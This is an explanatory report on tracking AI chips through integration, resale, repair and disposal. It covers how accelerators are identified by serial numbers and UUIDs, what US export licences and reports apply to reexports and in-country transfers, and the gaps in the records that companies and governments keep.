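# Chain-of-custody reporting for AI chips through resale and decommissioning

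## What is a chain of custody for AI chips, and who keeps the records now?

A chain of custody for AI chips is an unbroken record of who held each chip, where, and when it changed hands. No public authority keeps such a record from the factory to the scrapyard. Companies that handle the chips keep partial records for their own purposes, and governments collect some at the border. These records matter because the United States restricts where the most powerful AI chips may go, and a chip can change hands several times after the export that officials first reviewed.

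An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the vast numbers of multiplications and additions needed to train an AI model and then to run it, which engineers call "inference". Most accelerators in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games. The American company NVIDIA dominates the market, with a share of 80 to 95 percent according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security. Most of the evidence about where AI chips go therefore concerns NVIDIA's chips.

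### A chip's life after manufacture

NVIDIA designs chips and pays other companies to make them. For the production it is bringing to the United States, NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC as the chipmaker in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL as the packagers, who mount the silicon on a base with its connections, and Foxconn and Wistron as the assemblers of finished machines in Texas. Three companies therefore handle a chip on that route before it reaches a customer.

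The assemblers are integrators, companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build accelerators into servers or racks and sell the finished machines. A data-center server typically holds eight GPUs. Integrators sell some machines directly to the company that will run them and others to distributors. Distributors sell to resellers, who may sell to further resellers. For large orders, the buyer, the integrator and NVIDIA often negotiate together, according to Grunewald and Fist. When a buyer places a small order through a reseller, NVIDIA may never learn the buyer's name.

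The first buyer might be a cloud company, an AI laboratory or a university. It installs the servers in its own building or in rented space, and may let tenants run their work on them. When a board fails, a repairer fixes or replaces it. When newer chips make the old ones uneconomic, the owner sells them to a reseller or hands them to a scrapper. The scrapper is often a firm in IT asset disposition (ITAD), the trade that wipes, resells, recycles or destroys retired equipment. Few chips need to follow this exact sequence. A chip may be repaired several times, or pass between resellers for months without being used.

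NVIDIA reaches many of its end customers through other companies, and its disclosures suggest that it has only a partial view of where its chips go. *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, such as distributors, integrators and cloud companies, from indirect customers further down the supply chain. For data-center sales to customers with headquarters in Taiwan, NVIDIA estimates that 76 percent of revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe. That estimate is enough for shareholders, but it is little use to an investigator who wants to know which warehouse received a given server. NVIDIA also warns in its annual report that inventory held by distributors and integrators can lead it to misjudge demand. The company may well have better information than it publishes.

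### Custody, ownership and use

A chain of custody is most familiar from the handling of evidence. NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic scientists, defines it as a chronological record of an item's transfer, handling and storage "from its point of collection to its final return or disposal". CISA's *Chain of Custody* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, applies the idea to equipment. The record covers each person and organization that handles an asset, and the date, time and purpose of each transfer.

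Both definitions include information that ordinary sales paperwork for chips lacks. The forensic definition extends the record through disposal, when a chip is worth least and its owner has the least reason to track it. CISA's definition includes purpose, which matters because under export law the same chip in the same building can be lawful for one use and unlawful for another. Both definitions also require an unbroken record. If nobody can identify the third holder, even careful records from the fourth can't connect the chip to its first sale.

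Different parties can have custody, ownership and use of the same chip. Custody is physical possession, ownership is legal title, and use is running work on the chip. Suppose a leasing company in Dublin buys 64 servers and places them in a local operator's data center in Malaysia, and a drug-discovery firm in Seoul rents the computing power by the month. The Dublin company owns the chips, the Malaysian operator has custody of them, and the Seoul firm uses them.

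Ownership, location and use can each change independently. If the Dublin company sells the servers to a bank, the owner changes but the machines stay where they are. If the operator trucks them to another of its buildings, their location changes but their owner does not. If the Seoul firm cancels and another tenant signs up, the use changes, and no shipping document records it. A register of shipments would record only the move, and a register of owners would record only the sale, so neither would show the change of tenant.

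### The US rules in plain words

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of end user or end use within one foreign country). The EAR classify goods by code. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and assemblies that contain them, so a chip stays controlled after an integrator puts it in a server.

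Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the width of the larger number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their results are added together.

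The rule gives the example of a chip with an advertised speed of 300 teraFLOPS, or 300 trillion operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. Halving 300 gives 150 MacTOPS, and 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same result, since 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest result is used. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

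The rule uses that example because 4,800 is a threshold: in the 2023 text, a chip with that TPP or more falls under 3A090 regardless of its size. Data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also fall under it if their performance density is high enough. The top tier requires at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter, which for a chip at the 1,600 minimum means an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a path for exporting some chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of such exports if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 (roughly 1,310 teraFLOPS at 16 bits) and its memory bandwidth is also under a limit.

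Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the group includes China and, for export-control purposes, Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau alongside the group. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that the government did not authorize. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if the sender meets reporting conditions.

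The same rule extended a system that had mostly followed the hardware to cover how the hardware is used. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A data center could therefore rent computing to a customer in a country to which nobody could ship the chips without a license, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). For companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, the new control starts above 12 million TPP of computing, the equivalent of 2,500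 chips like the one in the worked example. It also covers a change of use after the original export. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies whether or not the chip's current holder took part in the original transaction. That holder may therefore have a legal duty without having any of the earlier paperwork.

### Who holds the pieces

The chip designer has records of its sales to direct customers, the serial numbers of what it shipped, and any warranty claims. The integrator can match chips to the servers it built and servers to the customers it invoiced. The shipper has a waybill that lists the sender, the recipient and the sender's description of the goods. Customs offices have declarations. Exporters in the United States file theirs through the Automated Export System, and the official estimate is that each filing takes three minutes.

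After delivery, the records become more private. A data center keeps an inventory of the machines in its racks and a list of tenants, and a lender keeps a list of the servers it holds as collateral. A recycler keeps intake lists and copies of the certificates it issues for wiped or shredded equipment. These files were not designed to be combined. One is organized by invoice and another by rack position, and a recycler may record only the weight of the load.

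Nobody has a general duty to combine these records. US rules require companies to keep export records for five years, but each company keeps its own. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law even rewards some ignorance. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that meets the minimum of due diligence therefore has little to gain from finding out more. Grunewald and Fist advocate tougher enforcement, and they offer no measurements to support this argument about incentives. NVIDIA has responded to reports of smuggling by saying that illicit trade would burden its business. The industry's trade association says some chip companies do more than the law requires, by auditing distributors' sales data or forbidding customers to resell. It does not name these companies,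 and a contract with the first buyer does not bind later buyers.

### Why people want the record, and why others resist it

Export officials want a continuous record because they cannot act on a missing chip until someone notices it is missing. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and the width of that range reflects how little anyone can see. Others want to know who holds computing power because access to it limits who can build the most capable AI systems. An undated memo to the Commerce Department, *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, proposes registering chips and reporting transfers partly for that reason. The first objection is cost. Grunewald and Fist expect reporting to be cheap, since large sellers probably track most of the information already, though the memo, which also supports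 reporting, says existing due-diligence burdens fall unevenly on exporters. Trade secrets are a harder objection to answer, because a record of who bought how many chips would reveal sellers' customers and each buyer's capacity. A US register of machines in Johor or São Paulo would also be a foreign government's record of local property. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was considering its own law to supervise data centers and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

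The table lists the usual events in a chip's life and the parties who would ordinarily learn of each. When a transfer needs a license, BIS learns of the planned transfer from the application.

| Life stage | Event | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A foundry makes the chip and a packager mounts it | Designer, foundry, packager |
| Integration | An integrator builds the chip into a server or rack | Integrator; designer, for large orders |
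| Distribution | The server passes through distributors and resellers | Each seller and its own buyer |
| Export | The server crosses a border | Exporter, carrier, customs |
| Installation | The first buyer puts the server into service | Buyer, data-center operator, any lender |
| Rental | A tenant starts or stops running work | Whoever rents out the computing, and the tenant |
| Resale | Title passes to a new owner, with or without a shipment | Seller, buyer, any broker or lender involved |
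| Repair | A repairer fixes or replaces a board | Owner, repairer; manufacturer, if under warranty |
| Scrapping | An ITAD firm strips, recycles or shreds the machine | Last owner, ITAD firm |

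## What happens to a chip's identity when it is built into a server?

An accelerator keeps its own serial number when an integrator builds it into a server, but most later paperwork refers to the server. The server's serial number belongs to the case and doesn't by itself identify the accelerators inside. To trace a particular chip, an investigator needs a list matching accelerator serial numbers to server serial numbers. The integrator can make that list during assembly but has no general duty to give it to the buyer.

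### From die to rack

A foundry makes many copies of a processor on a disc of silicon, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A packager mounts the die in a package, usually beside stacks of memory. Some recent accelerators have two dies in one package, so the word "chip" can be ambiguous. The package goes onto a circuit board that supplies it with power and data. The board is called a card if it plugs into a standard expansion slot, and a module if it bolts onto a larger board, called a baseboard. A baseboard typically connects eight modules to one another. An integrator puts the baseboard into a case with conventional processors, storage and network ports to make a server, and several servers fill a rack.

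The serial number on the card or module is the most useful number for tracing. NVIDIA (2023) states in its guide to finding serial numbers that every GPU has a printed serial number with a barcode. The server's operator can read the same number without opening the case by running nvidia-smi, a program that works with NVIDIA's driver. According to NVIDIA's manual for the program, it also reports a UUID (universally unique identifier), which never changes and isn't printed on any label. Someone holding the board can therefore read only the serial number.

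NVIDIA describes the serial number as globally unique but warns that several GPUs on one board may share one. The number identifies the board, so it would stay with the old board if a repairer moved the chip to a new one. A register meant to count processors should also include the UUID.

Some other numbers in the program's output identify a position rather than a particular chip. The driver's index for a GPU can change when the machine restarts, and the GPU's bus address can change when a technician moves cards. One GPU can also appear to software as several smaller ones if the operator has partitioned it.

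A chip is harder to identify than the board that carries it. Packagers usually mark the chip's package with a part number and production codes, but in a working server a heat sink covers them. A manufacturer can also fix a number in the die by burning microscopic fuses during testing. Reading that number requires powering the chip and using software that the designer supports. NVIDIA's manual does not specify whether the UUID comes from such fuses or from memory on the board. The board has a small permanent memory, the infoROM, for configuration and state data. A checksum shows whether those data are corrupt, but it can't prove that nobody rewrote them.

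The baseboard and the server each have their own serial number. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. NVIDIA explains how to read GPU serial numbers through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, and through Redfish, an industry standard for querying servers. Its sample Redfish output has separate serial-number fields for the baseboard and a GPU module, although both contain the same number, presumably a placeholder. NVIDIA cautions that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers.

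On some systems, nvidia-smi can also report the serial number of the chassis that holds a GPU, along with its slot and tray, so a single query can match the GPU to its chassis. An owner who never received the integrator's list could use these queries to make a new one, but it would show the GPUs currently in the machine, which may differ from those the integrator installed.

| Level | Usual identifier | Form | Who can read it |
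|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Number set during manufacture | Fixed in silicon | The designer; others only through supported software |
| Package | Part number, production codes | Printed | Anyone who removes the heat sink |
| Module or card | Serial number and UUID | Serial number printed and electronic; UUID electronic only | Anyone holding the board (serial number); the server's operator (both) |
| Baseboard | Serial number, part number | Electronic, usually with a label | Server administrator, repairer |
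| Server | Integrator's serial number | Label on the case, often electronic too | Anyone at the rack; server administrator |
| Rack | Integrator's serial number or operator's asset tag | Label, sometimes electronic | Anyone in the room |

### Counting chips, servers and dollars

Each company counts the thing it sells. The foundry counts chips, the designer counts modules, cards or baseboards, and the integrator counts servers. The leasing company in Dublin has 64 servers, which can also be counted as 512 modules, 64 baseboards or perhaps 16 racks, and which may all cross a border as one shipment.

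Converting a server count into a chip count is easy if the record gives the model and the number of GPUs in each server. A dollar value is much less useful. If an invoice shows $20 million of eight-GPU servers, and such servers cost between $250,000 and $400,000 each, the shipment could contain 50 to 80 servers, or 400 to 640 GPUs.

Chips still count under export law after they are built into a server. Morrison Foerster points out that the new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies to covered US-origin items even when they are part of a foreign-made product. If each server holds eight of the chips from the earlier worked example, an operator would cross the control's threshold at the 313th server. The operator can calculate this from the chips' model and quantity, without any serial numbers. Serial numbers are needed only to check whether the chips in a building are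 the same ones that a seller shipped there.

### What exporters declare

US export filings contain a good deal of information about a shipment but have no field for the serial number of a chip or a server. The eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, lists every field. An exporter must give a description, a ten-digit commodity code, a quantity, a weight and a value, plus the export-control classification and license number where they apply. It must also name the recipient abroad, but may name a reseller if it doesn't know the end user.

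The quantity on an export filing depends on the commodity code. GPUs shipped as integrated circuits have their own code and are counted individually, according to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a page on a website that compiles Census Bureau data. Digital processing units, a category that appears to include many servers, are also counted individually, according to Base's *Schedule B 8471.50.01.50*. An accurate filing would therefore count eight loose GPUs as eight, but a server containing eight GPUs as one.

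The export filing system can handle individual identifiers. Exporters of used vehicles must already report each vehicle's identification number, its title number and the state that issued the title. The eCFR text also lets other agencies require more data elements, so adding a serial-number field for accelerators would not need a new kind of filing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects serial numbers for some goods through separate reports. Under its *Special Reporting and Notification*, as it stood in March 2026, companies that export certain high-performance computers to listed countries must report the model and serial numbers by the end of the following month, along with the end user and waybill number. Companies that export more than 100 thermal cameras of a particular type to some destinations must report the serial number of every camera that has one.

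A fast enough AI server could fall under the computer rule. But the rule measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI work rarely needs, and it does not mention the serial numbers of parts inside the computer. The same regulations require some foundries to report the product names and quantities of advanced AI chips each quarter, but not their serial numbers.

In November 2026, BIS introduced reports for shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries. The reports come from whoever makes the transfer; Morrison Foerster lists exporters, reexporters and transferors. Some of these will be resellers that have never seen inside the machines they sell.

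### Two swapped modules

Suppose an integrator sells a server with the serial number S-100, containing modules M-1 to M-8. The invoice shows only the server's number, and the integrator's list has the eight module numbers. A year later, a technician replaces M-3 and M-7 with M-21 and M-22, perhaps under warranty. The server record is still correct, because S-100 is in the same rack and has the same owner, but two of the eight entries in the chip record are now wrong.

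An inspector would not detect the swap by checking the label on the case or by counting the GPUs, since there are still eight. Comparing module serial numbers would reveal the swap, but not where M-3 and M-7 had gone.

The importance of the swap depends on what the list is meant to record. If the technician had exchanged two modules for two from another server in the same building, a list that assigns modules to servers would contain four errors, while one that assigns them only to buildings would still be correct. Recording only the building therefore requires fewer updates, but an inspector has to search more machines to find a module.

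### Why the list stays with the integrator

Integrators have ordinary commercial reasons to keep the list. When a customer returns a failed module, the integrator needs to confirm that it sold the module and that the warranty is still valid, and it may then have a claim against its own supplier. If a batch of modules turns out to be defective, the list shows which servers contain them. Neither purpose requires the integrator to know about later owners or repairs by others.

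The list is useful for tracing a chip backward. If customs officers find a loose module in a warehouse, NVIDIA can look up which integrator bought it, and the integrator can look up the server and the customer. Neither company has the records needed to trace the module beyond that customer.

Sellers would need a common format to pass the list on with each sale. For each module, the list would include the server's serial number, the module's serial number and UUID, the model, and the date someone read them. The integrator could digitally sign the file so that a later buyer could detect changes. The buyer would read the numbers from the machine, compare them with the file, and add an entry whenever it replaced a module. A thousand servers would produce 8,000 entries, which would fit in a spreadsheet.

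A reseller that never switches the machines on could forward the file it had received, but it couldn't confirm that the modules in a sealed box still matched. Some chips do pass through a neutral party on the way. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the licensing policy of January 2026, which makes independent testing in the United States a condition for exporting certain chips to China. A laboratory that already has the chips could record their serial numbers at little extra cost.

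### Objections from the trade

The worry about trade secrets applies to these files too. A reseller may fear that a manufacturer who learns its customer's name will approach that customer directly. This is much less of a concern when the files are handed over privately, because a list of parts needs no names or prices, and each buyer would receive only the list for its own machines.

It works less well for a central register, where somebody could combine the lists with sales records. Replacing each serial number with a scrambled version, or hash, would add little protection. The serial numbers in NVIDIA's examples have 13 digits, so at most ten trillion are possible. A computer that tested ten billion a second could match every number to its hash in about 17 minutes. The register would need to scramble the numbers with a secret key, and its users would have to trust whoever held the key.

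Integrators may also worry about liability if a list goes out of date. Dating the file would remove most of that risk, since the seller would vouch only for what the machine contained on the day of sale. But a better file format would not solve the incentive problem that Grunewald and Fist identified.

The burden would be heaviest for small resellers and for owners of older servers whose controllers can't report GPU serial numbers, because they would have to start up or open each machine before every sale.

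A parts list also wouldn't stop a seller who is willing to falsify documents. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case US prosecutors announced in December 2025, members of a smuggling network allegedly put fictitious branding on AI chips and declared them as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Morrison Foerster puts the chips' value at $160 million or more. People who would disguise chips this way wouldn't attach an honest list of serial numbers. The list would be more useful to buyers, because a data center or lender offered used servers with no file, or with modules that didn't match the file, would have a reason to ask questions before paying.

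## Which transfers need a license or a report under US law?

A sale of AI chips between two companies in the United States normally needs neither an export license nor a report to the government. If the chips go abroad, whether a license or report is required depends on the destination country, where the company that will use them is headquartered, and what it will do with them. The rules continue to apply after the first export, so a company in Japan or Malaysia may need a US license to resell a server that it bought lawfully from a local seller.

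### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

None of these definitions mentions ownership. Suppose the leasing company in Dublin sells its servers in Malaysia to a bank, and the same operator keeps running them for the same tenant. The end user and end use arguably have not changed, so there may be no in-country transfer. If the operator instead moves the servers to its own building in Thailand, it has reexported them, even without a sale.

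It is harder to say whether a company takeover counts as a transfer. If an investor buys all the shares of a firm that runs servers in Johor, the same firm still uses the same machines for the same work, so the takeover hardly fits the wording of the definition. But the firm now has a different ultimate parent, and much of the law on chips depends on who that is.

Under the EAR, a stop along the way does not change a shipment's destination. If a seller ships goods to Singapore knowing that they will continue to Thailand, the destination is Thailand. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the release is a "deemed export". The licensing rules for advanced chips exempt deemed exports, according to the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (text as of June 2026).

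### Chips that have never been in the United States

US export law applies to an item regardless of who holds it. An item made in the United States stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever it goes. A foreign-made item can also become subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule can make them subject to US rules even if they contain no American parts. The rule covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. AI chips can fall under it because chip designers depend heavily on American design software, and foundries on American manufacturing tools.

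If a Taiwanese integrator puts eight such processors in a server and sells it to an operator in Malaysia, the sale needs a US license, even though the server has never been in the United States and neither company is American. The November 2026 rule repealed the regulation that had extended US controls to sales like this one, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

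BIS can claim jurisdiction abroad much more easily than it can get evidence from there. It can penalize an American exporter and cut a foreign company off from American goods. But it can't search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysian help, and it may not know the warehouse exists.

### The country licenses of November 2026

BIS put the current rules into force on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so details may still change. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, as Executive Order 14434 requires, so searching the text for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of the provisions.

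The rule restores earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Licenses for sales to China have separate conditions, and some approved buyers elsewhere can receive chips without a license for each shipment.

For the five added countries, the requirement covers shipments "to or within" the country. A Malaysian company that sells a server to another Malaysian company for the buyer's own use therefore needs a US license, just as an exporter in Texas would. This part of the rule bears most directly on resale because it covers transfers that cross no border and involve no customs declaration.

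The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list without a new round of rulemaking, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also warns governments that tolerate evasion of possible consequences, including restrictions on imports from their countries, stricter licensing for chips, and temporary bans on exports to the foreign companies involved. These threats partly make up for the bureau's lack of police powers abroad, though the penalties would affect whole countries as well as smugglers.

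For goods already on their way when the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster describe a conditional grace period of 30 days.

Applying for a license takes longer than filing an export declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives official estimates of 29.7 minutes for the application form and three minutes for an export filing. The applicant must then wait for a decision. A license permits a delivery to a named buyer but records only what the parties plan to do, so somebody would still have to confirm that the delivery took place.

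Many rich countries with large data centers are in none of these groups. For example, a sale to a Japanese-owned company in Japan generally needs no license under the country rules. The system therefore collects most of its information where the US government expects diversion, and little about a chip's earlier history in countries the government trusts.

### The exclusion for American companies

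Sales to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the new license for the five countries, as long as somebody reports the sales. Morrison Foerster explains that either the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) or the end user must be such a company. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without applying for a license.

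The exclusion is available because of the American buyer's status, but the seller must file the report, even when the server is sold within Malaysia. Without the report, the exclusion does not apply and the sale needs a license.

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended Part 743 of the EAR, which contains its special reporting requirements. The filing instructions are on the BIS website under "Exclusion Note Submission". The agency warns on its home page that the instructions may change and asks companies to check for updates. This makes it easy for BIS to fix a badly designed form, but it is less convenient for a foreign reseller that sells one used server a year and has never dealt with the agency.

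The older reports in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, as it stood in December 2025, show how differently such a duty can work:

| Report | Who files | When | Reexports and in-country transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact among 42 countries | Exporter | Twice a year | No |
| High-performance computers sent to listed countries | Exporter | By the end of the month after export | No |
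| Certain thermal cameras | Exporter | Twice a year | No |
| Advanced AI chips made for certain designers | Foundry | Within 30 days after each quarter | Yes |

Foreign resellers have no part in the first three. The foundry report does cover movements abroad, but it comes from the chip's manufacturer and doesn't track the chip past the designer that ordered it. Foundries can also leave out authorized designers that are on a BIS-approved list. The new exclusion reports cover sales much further down the chain, because they can come from the third or fourth seller of a finished machine.

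These reports still do not add up to a register of American AI chips abroad. If a company moves a server between two of its own buildings in Malaysia, the end user stays the same, and usually the end use does too. The move is therefore not an in-country transfer and triggers no report under the exclusion, so the address in the original filing may be out of date within a week.

The exclusion also does not pass to the next owner. When the American company replaces its servers and sells the old ones to a Malaysian hosting firm, the sale needs a license because the buyer does not qualify. A company that has sent its equipment to Malaysia for years without applying for a license could easily overlook this.

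### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published on January 15, 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the top tier would have been exempt from licensing. License applications would have had a presumption of approval for the middle tier and a presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which included China.

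Companies did not have to comply fully with the rule until May 15, 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. But in June 2026 the regulations in the eCFR still listed a license requirement for top-tier chips sent "to or within any destination worldwide".

The repeal removed several license exceptions and a separate control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for manufacturing. Chips can cross several borders before the server is finished, so requiring a separate license for each step would be a considerable burden.

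### Buyers with a Chinese parent

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send advanced chips to any company abroad that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the requirement as worldwide and puts the number of arms-embargoed countries at the time at 22. The requirement covers a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Germany, for example, even though Germany is on none of the country lists.

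A dispute over this requirement arose in 2026 because of how BIS had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2023 requirement originally had its own paragraph. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into another section and merged it with the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, sellers could reasonably ask whether the old one had lapsed with them.

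On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement covered only buyers without a Chinese parent company. Less than three weeks later, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

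The disagreement is about whether the 2023 requirement stayed in force in the meantime. If it did, every unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore during that year was a violation. If BIS had in effect suspended it, the sales were permitted at the time. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* treated the requirement as suspended, reporting that the Commerce Department had created the opening itself and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it.

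Law firms mostly accepted the agency's reading, though some were more sympathetic to sellers than others. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* treats the 2023 requirement as having stayed in force throughout. Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a blanket safe harbor. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) acknowledges an earlier ambiguity and attributes it to how the government withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

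The written law favors BIS, because the regulations required a license for these sales throughout that year. The only question was which part of the requirement the agency had promised not to enforce. Sellers have a better argument about fairness, because BIS took a year to publish an answer. BIS also said that it had received questions on the point, which suggests that the answer was not obvious.

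Until further notice, the guidance did not require legitimate data-center operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips. But BIS also referred companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing their own violations, so it evidently thought that some sellers might have violations to report. To check, a seller must go back through a year of orders and identify each buyer's ultimate parent, which it may never have recorded.

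The November rule, which added a control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, also led to a similar argument over whether earlier deployments were legal. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements on that question contestable.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added another ownership test, which applied the restrictions on companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties, to affiliates they own. BIS suspended the rule two months later and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because any subsidiary of a Chinese parent already needs a license for the most advanced chips. It matters more when the listed owner is in a country outside Country Group D:5.

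### What a seller must know, and what it must keep

Whether a seller has broken the law can depend on what it knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty that a fact is true and awareness of a high probability that it is. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it had been told or deliberately avoided finding out. If a new customer in Malaysia gives a billing address in Shenzhen, the seller gains little protection by choosing not to ask about the customer's parent company.

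License requirements based on the destination country apply regardless of what the exporter knows, so a server sent to Thailand needs a license even if the exporter honestly believes it does not. The control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, however, applies when the party making the transfer has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will be used in such a data center. For that control, the seller's customer file is the main evidence of whether the seller needed a license.

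Knowledge also matters for later owners, because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, service or dispose of an item if they know of an EAR violation involving it. This is probably why the May guidance gave an assurance about using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips. Without it, an operator that learned its servers had arrived without a required license might have had to switch them off.

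The prohibition gives buyers of used chips a reason to check where the chips came from, but it also discourages them from looking too closely. A data center that discovers a past violation involving its server may not lawfully use or resell it. One that asked only routine questions is better off, provided it did not deliberately avoid the truth. Grunewald and Fist described this incentive problem for exporters, but it extends to everyone further down the chain. A public process for clearing a server's history, with protection for buyers who come forward, might reduce the problem.

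The duty to keep export records can expire while the hardware is still in use. Exporters must keep contracts, invoices, correspondence and similar papers for five years after the export, any later reexport or diversion they know about, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. An exporter that ships a server in December 2026 and hears nothing more may therefore discard the file in December 2031, when the server could be with its third owner. If the exporter learns in 2030 that somebody has reexported the server, the five years start again, so staying in touch with customers can mean having to keep records longer.

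The rule covers export transactions, so it does not normally apply to a company that sells a used server to another company in Ohio. If that server later turns up in a country where it should not be, the exporter may have an invoice from its supplier, but the supplier before that may have kept no records.

### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan require

Countries along a chip's route have their own export rules. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The government relied on its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets it control goods that are not on its standard list. That October, US Senator Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials with beginning to crack down on diversion and urged the Commerce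 Department to help them screen foreign investors and identify the real owners of new data-center companies. This would also make the US headquarters test easier to apply, since US exporters have few ways to check who owns a new company in Malaysia.

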